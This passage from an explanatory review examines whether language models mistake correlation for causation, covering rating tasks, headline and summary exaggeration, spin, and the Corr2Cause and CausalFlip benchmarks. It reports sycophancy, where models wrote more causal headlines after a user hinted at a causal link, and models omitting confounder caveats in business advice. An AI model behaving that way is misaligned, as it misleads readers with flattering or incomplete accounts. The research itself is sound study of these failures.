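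The prompt also told the models to answer with only a number, so the test measured first impressions. This matches the human experiment, where the instructions asked people not to take notes, but it means the test can't show whether a model that counted the patients would still call the medicine effective. And because the scale had no ratings for a harmful medicine, even random errors would have pushed a model's average above zero.

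### How much of the error remains

Carro and colleagues tested whether each model's ratings centred on zero and found that none did, with p-values below 0.001. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the test they used, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, normally discards zeros and compares the positive values with the negative ones. Since negative ratings were impossible, a model that answered zero 990 times out of 1,000 and gave ten positive ratings would still have had a p-value below 0.001.

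A small sample can also justify a rating above zero, up to about 34 when 13 of 16 patients recover in each group. Paracetamol raises a different problem because it does reduce fever. Given decades of experience with it, a doctor would be wrong to conclude from a list of 20 to 100 patients that it is useless. The models were asked for a rating "based on this information" but were not told to ignore everything else. Removing paracetamol and similar drugs would not improve the models' results much, though, because they rated the invented treatments at least as highly.

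GPT-4o-Mini's ratings were wrong by any reasonable standard, even allowing for small samples. It never answered zero in the single run, and its average rating was about 75, halfway between "quite effective" and "totally effective". Establishing that a model makes the error is the first step in showing that it inherited the error from humans. The evidence of error is weaker for Claude and Gemini, because a large share of their ratings could mean "I don't know".

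Carro and colleagues had no human baseline, and they judged existing human results too different in method to serve as one. Their caution is understandable. Claude's mean of 43.5 in the single run equals the mean Shankar and colleagues found among people when most patients took a useless drug. But Claude's answers were all zeros and fifties, so the matching means give little indication of whether it judged the evidence as people do.

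### Two versions of one example

Carro and colleagues print one full list of 32 patients, but the contingency table they use to summarise it does not match the list.

| | a | b | c | d | Took the medicine | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted from the printed list | 13 | 13 | 3 | 3 | 26 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| Summary table | 13 | 3 | 13 | 3 | 16 of 32 | 26 of 32 |

ΔP is zero in both the printed list and the summary table. In the list, most patients took the medicine and half recovered, while in the table, half took it and most recovered. The list could therefore produce a cause-density effect, and the table an outcome-density effect. A model might show one effect without the other. Shavit treats them as separate failures, the first a failure to correct for how common the cause is and the second a failure to correct for how common the outcome is.

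The researchers' description of their algorithm is too ambiguous to show which version the models saw, and different lists may have followed different patterns. Someone could check their public code, and the answer would change how to interpret the ratings. If half the patients recovered, as in the printed list, a model that confused the medicine's effectiveness with the recovery rate would answer 50, which was Claude's usual answer. If 80% recovered, the same confusion would produce 80, which is closer to GPT-4o-Mini's usual answer.

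The order of the patients is another problem. The example list that Carro and colleagues print starts with 13 patients who took the medicine and recovered, and ends with 13 who took it and did not recover. In the human experiment that García‐Arch and colleagues reanalysed, the patients appeared in random order. Carro and colleagues suggest that starting with treated patients who recovered could raise a model's ratings, and they recommend testing this. If they gave the models lists in the printed order, the order could explain some of the apparent illusion.

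The reported statistics also contain a mistake. The tables for temperature 1 and temperature 0 give identical means, medians and standard deviations for all three models, to two decimal places. One table should summarise 10,000 ratings per model and the other 1,000, so one is almost certainly a copy of the other. The single run at default temperature gave similarly high ratings, so that finding doesn't depend on these tables. However, the claim that the results were consistent across all three settings has no supporting figures for temperature 0.

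### Three ways to arrive at the same rating

Carro and colleagues' data cannot show whether a model gives too much weight to joint presence. All the lists had ΔP equal to zero and used the same 80/20 split, so the four cell counts rose and fell together with list length, and no analysis can separate their contributions to the rating. Null contingencies with a wider range of proportions would help, but they still could not show which recovery rate a model is using, because the rate in a null contingency is the same among treated patients, untreated patients and everybody.

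Consider three imaginary judges. One always answers 50. Another reports the recovery rate among treated patients and ignores the untreated ones. The last compares the evidence for and against the drug, but counts each treated patient who recovered three times:

rating = 100 × (3a + d − b − c) / (3a + b + c + d)

If this judge counted every patient once, it would give a rating of 0 to each of the four useless drugs below. Ratings run from −100 to 100, and a negative rating means the drug does harm.

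| | a | b | c | d | 100 × ΔP | Always 50 | Treated recovery rate | Triple weight on a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rare | 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 50 | 20 | 17 |
| Recovery common | 16 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 50 | 80 | 44 |
| Drug rare | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 17 |
| Drug common | 16 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 44 |
| Drug helps | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| Drug harms | 16 | 16 | 16 | 4 | −30 | 50 | 50 | 24 |

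The judges are nearly impossible to tell apart with only the "drug common" table, since they answer 50, 50 and 44. Carro and colleagues' printed list is of this kind, and the judges would answer 50, 50 and 45 to it. So even if a model consistently answered about 50 to such lists, we could not tell whether it was overweighting joint presence, repeating the recovery rate or picking the middle of the scale.

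The judges' ratings differ on the other tables. The judge who overweights joint presence gives higher ratings both when recovery is common and when the drug is common. The judge who repeats the treated recovery rate responds only to how common recovery is, and gives the helpful and harmful drugs the same rating. The judge with triple weight on joint presence rates the two drugs differently, but still gives the harmful one a positive rating.

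Shankar and colleagues showed the first four tables to people, whose mean ratings were 19, 44, 31 and 44. Tripling the weight of joint presence gives ratings close to these for three of the four tables. The match is partly luck, because the number three is made up and people used a different procedure. Still, similar ratings from a model would be much better evidence of a human-like error than a single average of 50.

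### An experiment to measure the weights

Estimating the weight of each cell requires varying it independently of the others. A simple way is to set each cell to either 4 or 16, which gives sixteen tables. Six of them have a ΔP of zero, including Shankar and colleagues' four. The drug helps in five of the remaining tables and harms in the other five.

The influence of a cell is then the average rating of the eight tables in which it is 16, minus the average rating of the eight in which it is 4. The imaginary judges, and one who answers with ΔP, would produce these results.

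| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 100 × ΔP | +30 | −30 | −30 | +30 |
| Always 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treated recovery rate | +30 | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| Triple weight on a | +43 | −28 | −28 | +17 |

Each kind of judge produces a different row. People's numbers should shrink from a to d, as their cell weights do. A model that had picked up the human habit should show the same order, including the smaller difference between b and c, which is absent for the judge that puts triple weight on cell a.

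This would take only 1,600 ratings per model, 100 for each table, compared with the 10,000 per model that Carro and colleagues collected for the main part of their experiment. If the ratings varied as widely as Gemini's, each number in the row would be accurate to within 2 or 3 points. Spreading the 100 ratings over different invented drugs, wordings and random orders of patients would be better than asking one question 100 times, because a model may respond unusually to one prompt.

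For the reasons given earlier, the prompt should say that a coin toss decided who got the drug. It should also allow a model to answer that it can't tell. On a scale from −100 to 100, a model that always picked the middle would rate every useless drug correctly and look free of the illusion. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same model would answer 50 and look badly biased. Using both scales would reveal that the model always picks the middle, as would the tables in which the drug helps or harms.

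Some lists should also have ten times as many patients in each cell. If a model still rates a useless drug at 50 after 400 patients, caution can't explain the rating.

People should rate the same tables as the models, with the same wording and scale. Some should see the patients one at a time, as in most psychology experiments, and some should see the list that the models get. Otherwise, a difference between people and models might come from the format.

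Each model should do the task in three ways: giving a number straight away, writing a chain of thought before answering, and writing and running a short program to count the patients. If a model gives too much weight to patients who took the drug and recovered, but only when it answers straight away, the problem is with its immediate judgments. If its chain of thought is wrong but its program is right, it probably miscounts long lists. If it runs the program, finds that 80% of patients recovered with the drug and 80% without it, and still calls the drug effective, it has misunderstood what the numbers mean. This would be the most troubling result, and a test that allows only immediate answers can't detect it.

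Recent models are unlikely to have trouble with the counting when they can use code. *CausalDS* (2026) is a benchmark for models that carry out data analysis themselves. All twelve models in its results, including GPT-6 and a model from Anthropic's Fable family, passed all 11 questions about associations in data, but pass rates on 13 questions about the effects of causes ranged from 8% to 100%. These models could clearly calculate a difference between two recovery rates. The results don't show whether they would do so unprompted when a user pastes in a list of patients and asks if a medicine works.

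### Tests that varied the evidence

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the sixteen-table experiment or anything equivalent for the medicine task. Two groups have varied the counts in related tasks.

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) asked GPT-4 how strongly a protein affected the expression of a gene. Each problem gave the number of DNA fragments that had been near the protein, the number that had not, and the number in each group that expressed the gene. Each group had 8, 16 or 32 fragments, and the number expressing the gene ranged from none to all. The cause and the outcome were therefore each common in some problems and rare in others.

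GPT-4's answers followed the data fairly well. When the protein could only promote expression, they had a correlation of 0.85 with the estimates of an ideal reasoner who starts out treating every causal strength as equally likely. GPT-4 was therefore not always answering 50 on this task. But its answers typically differed from the ideal estimates by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were less accurate when the protein could only suppress expression, with a correlation of 0.72 and a typical error of 0.26.

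An error of 0.2 is easily large enough to include a causal illusion. The reported fits pool all the problems, so they do not show how GPT-4 rated a protein that made no difference. Zhu and Griffiths did not estimate cell weights, though their set of problems would be well suited to doing so.

Zhu and Griffiths were more interested in what GPT-4 expected before seeing any data. To find out, they used its estimates to generate new data, asked it for new estimates from those data, and repeated this for twelve rounds in each of 100 chains. In theory, the estimates drift towards the model's initial expectations. GPT-4's expectations looked much like those that other researchers had obtained from people with the same method, although Zhu and Griffiths could only compare the graphs by eye. Using these expectations instead of uniform ones raised the correlation from 0.85 to 0.86 for proteins that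 promote expression, and from 0.72 to 0.79 for those that suppress it. GPT-4 may share people's expectations about causes, but on this evidence those expectations explain only a little of how it judges a given set of data.

The more recent test, *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026), compared nine models, including the newer GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, with about 100 people on each task. In one task, participants read 39 statements about animals from two groups and chose which group they would like a teammate from. The larger group had 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the smaller group had 9 and 4. Behaviour was good 69% of the time in both groups, so group and behaviour were unrelated (a null contingency), and the larger group and good behaviour were both common. The other task used reports about two companies, with 16 good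 and 8 bad for one, and 8 good and 4 bad for the other.

| | Chose the smaller group | Chose the smaller company |
|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% |
| Average of nine models | 15% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% |

Mai and colleagues conclude that models see illusory patterns more strongly than people do. The models did favour the larger group more consistently, but it is less clear that they were wrong to. Participants had to choose one group, with no option to call the two equally good. Someone who initially considers every rate of good behaviour equally likely should expect the larger group to behave well 19/28 of the time (67.9%) and the smaller group 10/15 (66.7%). The difference is tiny, but it is a reason to pick the larger group every time if a choice is required. An investor might also prefer the company with the longer record because there is less uncertainty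 about it.

The percentages also mean different things for people and models. People's leanings differ, so they partly cancel out across a hundred participants. But a hundred answers from GPT-5.2 all come from one model, so a slight preference can appear in nearly all of them. The 12% therefore shows that GPT-5.2 is consistent, not that it treats the link between group and behaviour as strong.

Mai and colleagues ran checks on four of the models. When the two groups had 13 statements each and the same share of good deeds, GPT-5.2 chose the group that had been smaller 41% of the time, up from 12% when the sizes differed. The amount of evidence therefore strongly affected its choices. When the groups were the same size but one behaved better, GPT-5.2 chose the worse one only 29% of the time, so the rates of good deeds also affected its choices.

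Another check happens to change only cell a. The researchers removed two good deeds from the larger group, leaving it with 16 good and 8 bad, and two good reports from the larger company. The smaller group now had the slightly better record. GPT-5.2 chose it 31% of the time, up from 12%, and GPT-4o chose it 22% of the time, up from 5%. Across four models and two tasks, the models chose the smaller option more often in seven of the eight cases, and the average increase over all eight was 10 percentage points. Joint presence clearly affects these choices. Testing whether it has too much influence would require removing two statements from each of the other cells in turn and comparing the changes.

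The researchers also looked inside three small open models with sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into features that people can try to label. Features for good behaviour were more than twice as active in total as features for bad behaviour. The statements described 27 good deeds and 12 bad ones, a ratio of 2.25, which could explain the difference without any overweighting. Stronger evidence came from adjusting these features, which made the three models choose the smaller group 18 to 29 percentage points more often. This shows that the features can influence the choice, but it does not separate good deeds by the larger group (cell a) from good deeds by the smaller one (cell c).

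Asking the models to reason step by step narrowed the gap between them and people. On average, they chose the smaller group 31 points less often than people did without a chain of thought, and 20 points less often with one. For the companies, the gap fell from 9 points to 6. It is hard to know what better reasoning should have done here, because a model that works out that both groups behave well 69% of the time still has to choose one, and the larger number of good deeds may be the only difference it can use to decide.

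## Headlines and summaries written from correlational studies

People are far more likely to ask a chatbot to summarise a study than to give it a list of patients and ask for a number from 0 to 100. The patient lists tested whether models see a correlation that isn't there. When a model writes a headline or summary, the correlation is usually in the data, but the model can present it as a cause by writing "prevents" when the study supports only "is linked to".

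### A thousand headlines

Carro and colleagues tested this with the same three 2024 models that had rated the medicines. They collected 1,000 abstracts, each reporting a correlation between two things with no plausible causal connection. One linked the number of psychology degrees to the name Benny. The models had to write a headline for each abstract, first as a journalist at a major news outlet and then as a senior researcher presenting their own findings on a university website.

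The researchers sorted the headlines by hand into four kinds of claim.

| Kind of claim | Example from the models' headlines |
|---|---|
| Correlational | Psychology degrees "are linked to" the name Benny |
| Hedged causal | Being called Niko "might be affecting" Mastercard's share price |
| Direct causal | Clean air in Hilo "is driving" a craving for avocado toast |
| No claim | Georgia's biology teachers "might hold the answer" to searches for "wart" |

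The coders agreed well. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.84 for the journalist headlines and 0.80 for the researcher headlines. The next table adds the direct and hedged causal claims together.

| Causal headlines | GPT-4o-Mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written as a journalist | 35.4% | 28.9% | 17.5% |
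| Written as a researcher | 30.1% | 30.9% | 12.9% |

The researcher role lowered the rate by about 5 percentage points for GPT-4o-Mini and Claude, more than chance would usually produce with 1,000 headlines. Gemini's rate rose by 2 points. Carro and colleagues connect this rise with evidence that universities exaggerate more than journals do, but a rise this small could be chance.

The prompt may have encouraged causal wording. *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2024), which reports a smaller version of the experiment with 100 abstracts, prints the journalist prompt in full. The prompt calls for a "catchy and engaging headline" while upholding journalistic honesty, and it describes the study as "a recent scientific experiment". None of the studies was an experiment, so this description gave the model some reason to infer a cause. Comparing these results with those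 from a plainer prompt would show how much of the exaggeration came from the instructions.

### Warnings and wrong hints

Some of the 1,000 abstracts warned that correlation does not imply causation, and others described the correlation in causal language. With the journalist prompt, 84.1% of Claude's headlines were correlational when the abstract did neither. That share rose only to 85.7% with the warning but fell to 71.7% with causal language. With the researcher prompt, causal language lowered Gemini's share from 72.8% to 61.6%.

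GPT-4o-Mini wrote slightly fewer correlational headlines when the abstract included the warning than when it used causal language, the opposite of what one would expect. With the researcher prompt, the shares were 59.2% and 61.6%, respectively. The journalist prompt produced a similarly small difference in the same direction.

The warning therefore seems to have had very little effect. But this comparison is observational, so abstracts with the warning may have differed from the others in other ways. A better test would be to add the warning to a random half of the abstracts and remove it from the rest.

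The smaller experiment also tested sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user's mistaken belief. In a second prompt, the user claimed that the study had uncovered "a fascinating and unexpected causal relationship". All three models then wrote more causal headlines, though Claude still wrote fewer than the other two had written without the hint. GPT-4o-Mini changed most, by 17% from a starting rate of 35%. This could mean a rise of 17 percentage points, to 52%, which is unlikely to be chance, or a relative increase of 17%, to 41%, which could easily be chance with only 100 headlines. The increase may also not reflect sycophancy, since an editor might reasonably trust a reporter who says that a study found a cause.

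### Abstracts written to sound silly

The models in Carro and colleagues' headline test were almost certainly summarising parody abstracts written by another language model. Carro and colleagues describe the texts as abstracts of observational research papers and name their source as the website Spurious Correlations. Its creator, Tyler Vigen, compared 25,156 variables with one another, picked out pairs that happened to match, and had a language model draft a paper about each. Vigen explains in *spurious scholar* that the prompts asked for papers that "look real but sound silly". The abstracts that Carro and colleagues quote are in the same style, and one describes a correlation between Will Smith films and electricity in Kosovo as "shockingly electrifying".

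The joking tone could have affected the results in either direction. "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power" counts as a direct causal claim, but it is a pun, and a model that writes it may only be matching the tone of the abstract. The absurdity is also a strong clue that the link isn't causal, since anyone with a little general knowledge can tell that a meme does not power wind turbines. General knowledge doesn't rule out that a vitamin prevents colds, so the same models might exaggerate more when they summarise serious research.

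### Press releases as a human baseline

To compare the models with people, Carro and colleagues use a figure of 22% from Yu, Wang and colleagues' *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases* (2020). Yu and colleagues matched 16,431 press releases with the observational health studies they described. In 6,244 cases, the abstract's conclusion used only correlational language. A program trained on hand-labelled sentences checked the headline of each press release and, if the headline made no claim, the first two sentences. It found that 1,391 of these 6,244 press releases, or 22%, made a direct causal claim.

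The models' rates include hedged claims such as "might be affecting", which Yu and colleagues left out because researchers often speculate in this way about a correlation. Excluding hedged claims from both counts would lower the models' rates, while including them in both would raise the human rate. Of the 2,076 opening sentences that Yu and colleagues labelled by hand, 27.4% made direct causal claims and 13.7% made hedged ones. The total, 41%, is higher than the rate for any of the three models, but it is too high to use as a baseline because some of those press releases described papers that had made causal claims themselves.

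Carro and colleagues also kept abstracts that used causal language. A causal headline for one of these may faithfully summarize a bad abstract, whereas Yu and colleagues counted only exaggeration that the press release had added. The press releases Yu and colleagues studied also covered topics where a causal link was plausible. A press officer who writes that traffic noise increases the risk of a stroke may be right even if the study didn't show it.

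Other human figures were available for comparison. Yu and colleagues found exaggeration in 25.3% of press releases from universities and 16.7% of those from journals. They also cite Sumner and colleagues, who found it in 33% of 462 press releases from British universities. When the same team reanalysed its data without distinguishing "may cause" from "is linked to", the rate fell to 19%. Human rates run from about 17% to 33%, and the models' six rates run from 13% to 35%. Because the human rates vary so much, almost any model rate in this region would have looked similar to a human one.

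A fair comparison would give models the papers behind the 6,244 press releases, ask them to write a press release headline for each one, and run the same program on those headlines. Yu and colleagues have published their code and data. Papers published after a model was trained would be better, because the model could not have seen the headlines people wrote for them.

### Broken mirrors and bad luck

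For their last experiment, on superstition, Carro and colleagues wrote 100 items. Each began with a common belief, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, followed by two invented people testifying that it was true. In the first person's story, the bad luck had started before the mirror broke, and the second person's story included a more ordinary possible cause. The model had to rate from 0 to 100 how likely the outcome was, given the supposed cause.

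| | GPT-4o-Mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 57.0 | 27.3 | 13.7 |
| Median rating | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Zeros | 1% | 3% | 8% |

Carro and colleagues interpret the ratings above zero as causal illusions and conclude that the models mostly overlooked the order of events. But the question was how likely bad luck is for someone who has broken a mirror, not whether the mirror caused it, and bad luck is common. Suppose that 30% of people have a bad year whether or not they break a mirror. The correct answer is then 30, even though ΔP is 0.30 − 0.30 = 0. Given that base rate, an answer of 0 would imply that breaking a mirror protects people from bad luck.

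Measuring belief in the superstition would also require asking how likely bad luck is for someone whose mirror is intact, then subtracting that answer from the first. If a model answered 57 to both questions, that would indicate pessimism about luck in general, not superstition. Some high ratings would still be hard to defend. For example, 57 would be far too high for seven years of bad luck, which few people have. But we can't tell from the averages whether a high rating reflects a mistaken belief about mirrors or a mistaken estimate of how often people are unlucky.

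GPT-4o-Mini gave the highest ratings and Gemini the lowest, as in the medicine task, but Claude wrote the fewest causal headlines. With only three models, this pattern could easily be a coincidence, but it could also mean that the two rating tasks partly measure how high a number each model tends to give.

### Summaries of real research

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared models with human experts at summarizing real papers. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals, and looked for conclusions broader than the evidence strictly covers. A conclusion counted as broad if it dropped the limits on who was studied, put a result into the present tense, or made a recommendation.

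Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries had one when the request was plain and when it included a warning against introducing inaccuracies.

| | Plain request | Warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The warning made the summaries worse for every model here except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee aren't sure why.

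*NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts describe new research for other doctors, had also summarized the 100 articles. The odds that a summary had a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts. The difference in percentages would be smaller. If 40% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, 76% of the models' would, which is less than twice the experts' share. The experts are also a demanding standard, and the models might compare better with university press officers.

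A broad claim need not be a causal one, and changing "did not increase" to "does not increase" is often harmless. But some of the changes also turned a correlation into a cause. One abstract reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes among women who had previously had it in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but they have published their data, so someone could recheck the summaries and count how many introduce a causal claim.

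*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the best human comparison, because people and models answered the same questions about the same texts. It studied spin, wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. The study used 30 abstracts of cancer trials in which the treatment had made no statistically significant difference to the main outcome, along with a version of each that earlier researchers had rewritten to remove the spin. Clinicians and cancer researchers had already rated how likely the treatments were to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 to 10. Spin raised the experts' ratings by 0.71 points and those of 22 language models by 3.38 points on average. Every model's rating rose by more than the experts' did.

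Many of the models could recognise spin when asked to look for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly classified 97% of the abstracts. Yet even the models that were good at this rated treatments higher when the abstract contained spin. The average increase fell to 1.14 points when models were asked to check for spin before rating the treatment.

These were randomised trials, so the models were overestimating an effect rather than mistaking a correlation for a cause. The rewritten abstracts also sometimes contained different information. One added death rates missing from the original, which could justify part of the difference in ratings. Still, the results suggest that models rely heavily on a paper's wording even when given its numbers, as Claude and Gemini seem to have done with causal language in the joke abstracts.

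Spin also carried over when the models rewrote the abstracts in plain language, judging by three models' ratings of the rewrites. People pass on exaggeration too. Sumner and colleagues found similar exaggeration in 58–86% of news stories based on exaggerated press releases, compared with 10–18% of stories based on accurate ones.

### Caution when asked for it

A test of newer models suggests that they can identify the problem but often don't mention it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four models released by mid-2026 on six correlations about companies that had adopted AI. In one, firms using AI had cut their labour costs by 15%, but they also differed from other firms in size and industry. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder. Each model gave 60 responses to an academic prompt and 60 to one asking for management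 advice. In a second run, Okumura asked the models to reconsider their advice "from the perspective of causal relationships".

| Cautious responses | Academic prompt | Request for advice | After reconsidering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

The academic prompt also asked the models to examine the data in terms of causal relationships, but the request for advice did not. The large drop therefore mainly shows that models discuss causation when asked and seldom raise it unprompted. Their caution also depended on what the user wanted. In five of the six scenarios, the user wanted help with a proposal or an explanation, and only 1 of 200 responses was cautious. In the sixth, the user asked how to judge another firm's results, and 34 of 40 responses were cautious.

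Okumura did not test people on the task, and a human consultant hired to help with a presentation might also leave out the confounders. Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the responses, including its own, and Okumura checked only 50 by hand, all of them advice from Opus 4.7. Most responses were also limited to about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), which could have cut off caveats near the end. But scoring errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 70 percentage points in every model.

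Hedging may be declining in published research as well. *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of machine-learning papers, compares abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use. Words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less frequent, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" hardly changed. Models may have removed hedges as they helped to write the abstracts, but other changes in the field over the same period could also explain the decline.

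### A habit that is common in the training text

The case for imitation is stronger here than in the medicine task, because people often use exaggerated causal wording when they write. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Who is more likely to make causal claims in observational studies?*, ran a trained classifier on the abstracts of 91,933 observational studies whose conclusions made a causal or correlational claim, and found unhedged causal claims in 31.7%. A model trained to predict the next word in such abstracts, and in press releases about the studies, will learn that causal words often follow correlational results. It could then exaggerate by reproducing the usual phrasing, without misjudging any evidence.

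Models have much less text to copy for the patient lists, since few texts consist of dozens of patient records followed by a rating from 0 to 100. Carro and colleagues point out that the models were close to the human rate on headlines but showed much more bias on ratings. This contrast is weak evidence, because the press releases are a poor baseline for the headlines and there is no baseline for the ratings.

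If models have copied the habit, they have copied a way of writing rather than a false belief about causes. The newer models could name the confounders as soon as Okumura asked them to reconsider. The difference hardly matters to a reader who sees only the headline, but it matters a great deal for fixing the problem, because a model that can already identify the confounders may only need a prompt to check its wording.

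If the models exaggerate more than the people they learned from, copying can't fully explain the errors. They overgeneralised more than the experts at *NEJM Journal Watch*, though they may have learned from less careful writers. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models may also learn to exaggerate during post-training, if human raters prefer confident and widely applicable answers. This could explain why several of the newer models they tested overgeneralised more than older ones. It would also fit the missing caveats in Okumura's business advice.

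Human exaggeration varies with study design and the author's country. After adjusting for topic and journal, Wang and Yu found that the odds of a causal claim were about 29% lower in cross-sectional studies, which measure everything at one point in time. The odds were nearly twice as high for Italian authors as for American ones. If models learned to exaggerate from human text, the frequency of their causal claims should vary in the same way when the study design or the author's country changes but the results don't. Nobody seems to have tested this.

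## Deducing causes from stated correlations

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Corr2Cause benchmark. A model reads which variables are correlated and which are independent, and has to say whether a causal claim follows. The variables are only letters, so the model can't rely on prior knowledge, such as that paracetamol works, and there is no journalistic wording that might lead it to exaggerate. The correlations are given, so it doesn't have to work them out from patient counts.

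### One item, step by step

Suppose there are three variables. A correlates with B, B correlates with C, and A is independent of C. Does it follow that A directly causes B?

Since A and C are independent, neither directly causes the other. A's correlation with B therefore can't run through C, so A and B must be directly linked, as must B and C. Each link can point either way, which leaves four possible causal structures.

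| Structure | Would A and C be correlated? |
|---|---|
| A → B → C | Yes |
| A ← B ← C | Yes |
| A ← B → C | Yes |
| A → B ← C | No |

Only the last structure fits, so B is the common effect of A and C, and the answer is yes. Jin and colleagues give an example in which eating junk food and watching television each correlate with obesity but not with each other.

Suppose instead that A and C are correlated but become independent when B is held fixed. Only the first three structures fit. A causes B in just one of them, so the answer is "no", meaning that the claim doesn't follow, not that it is false.

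These deductions need some strong assumptions. One is that no hidden variable influences two of the listed ones, which Jin and colleagues convey by describing a "closed system". Without that assumption, an old injury might cause both more television watching and weight gain, while poor sleep causes both more junk food eating and weight gain. The correlations would be the same even though neither habit caused obesity. One could still rule out obesity as a cause of either habit, because that would make the two habits correlated.

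Another assumption, called faithfulness, is that effects never cancel exactly. A drug might prevent strokes by lowering blood pressure but cause just as many through bleeding. The drug would correlate with blood pressure, and blood pressure with strokes, but the drug would be independent of strokes. The reasoning above would wrongly conclude that strokes affect blood pressure. The benchmark also rules out feedback loops, and it states every correlation as a fact, so there is no sampling error.

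### Building the items

Jin and colleagues listed all 6,325 distinct causal structures with two to six variables. They sorted these into 2,376 groups, each containing structures that observational data cannot distinguish. For each group, a program wrote out the correlations and independences, then made six kinds of claim about pairs of variables: that one causes the other, directly or indirectly and in either direction, or that they have a common effect or a common cause. The correct answer is yes only if the claim holds in every structure in the group.

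This produced 207,972 items, of which 1,162 form the test set. Nearly nine in ten test items have five or six variables. Most answers are "no", especially for small structures. Only three of the 90 items with three variables have the answer "yes", and all three come from the common-effect structure in the worked example.

Because of this imbalance, a model that always answered no would be right about 85% of the time. Researchers therefore usually report F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's yes answers that are correct) with recall (the share of true claims that it accepts):

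F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Always answering no scores 0, and a perfect model scores 100. Always answering yes scores 26.4.

### Scores in 2023

By this measure, the models of 2023 were almost unable to do the task. GPT-4 scored 29.1. The best of the seventeen, a small model already trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored 33.4. LLaMA-7B answered yes to nearly everything, and the smallest version of GPT-3 never correctly answered yes.

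The prompt told models to answer only yes or no, so they could not write out their reasoning. Jin and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 two solved examples and asked it to think step by step, but its score rose only from 21.7 to 25.4, still below the score for always answering yes.

Fine-tuning on about 206,000 items seemed to solve the problem. Jin and colleagues then tested changes that should not matter. They reworded the claims, for example replacing "directly causes" with "directly affects", and separately renamed the variables by reversing the alphabet, so A became Z and B became Y.

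| F1 after fine-tuning | Original items | Reworded | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.7 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| GPT2-Large | 94.3 | 56.0 | 32.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | 92.0 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.5 | 65.0 | 47.0 |

The models had apparently learned shortcuts. Claims with the words "a cause for", which describe indirect causes, are rarely true in the dataset, so a model can do well by rejecting them. Models could probably also infer answers from the variables' letters. Jin and colleagues built every structure so that causes come before their effects in the order of the variables. If the letters follow that order, as they appear to, "D causes A" is never correct, and the worked example would appear with C as the common effect. Reversing the alphabet would then put causes after their effects.

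### Similar questions with opposite answers

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to catch shortcuts of this kind. Its questions come in pairs that use the same events and similar words but have opposite answers. In one pair, the answer is no when the question is whether more umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon, and yes when the question is whether the monsoon causes both. The model is trained on one question from each pair and tested on the other.

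A model could still learn that the answer to questions of the first form is always no, so half of the pairs reverse the pattern. For example, typing practice does cause faster typing during a city's budget week, and budget week does not cause both. Wang and colleagues also varied the phrasing and wrote separate sets of 1,000 test questions for common causes, chains and common effects.

They tested one small model, Llama-3.2-3B. Guessing would score 50%.

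| Accuracy | Common cause | Chain | Common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Trained on answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Trained on reasoning and answers | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Same, with the reasoning gradually dropped from training | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results of answer-only training to matching on wording. But a model that answered each test question by repeating its twin's answer would get nearly everything wrong. A score of 52% suggests that the model learned very little from this training, rather than learning to match wording.

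The evidence from distraction is better. When Wang and colleagues put the same irrelevant passage before the reasoning in every training example, accuracy fell by 16 points on average for the model trained on full reasoning and by 9 points for the model trained with the reasoning gradually removed.

CausalFlip also differs from Corr2Cause in that its questions name real events and state no correlations, so a model has to remember, for example, that monsoons increase umbrella sales. The results concern how a small model learns from examples and don't show whether current models can deduce causes from correlations.

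### Reasoning models

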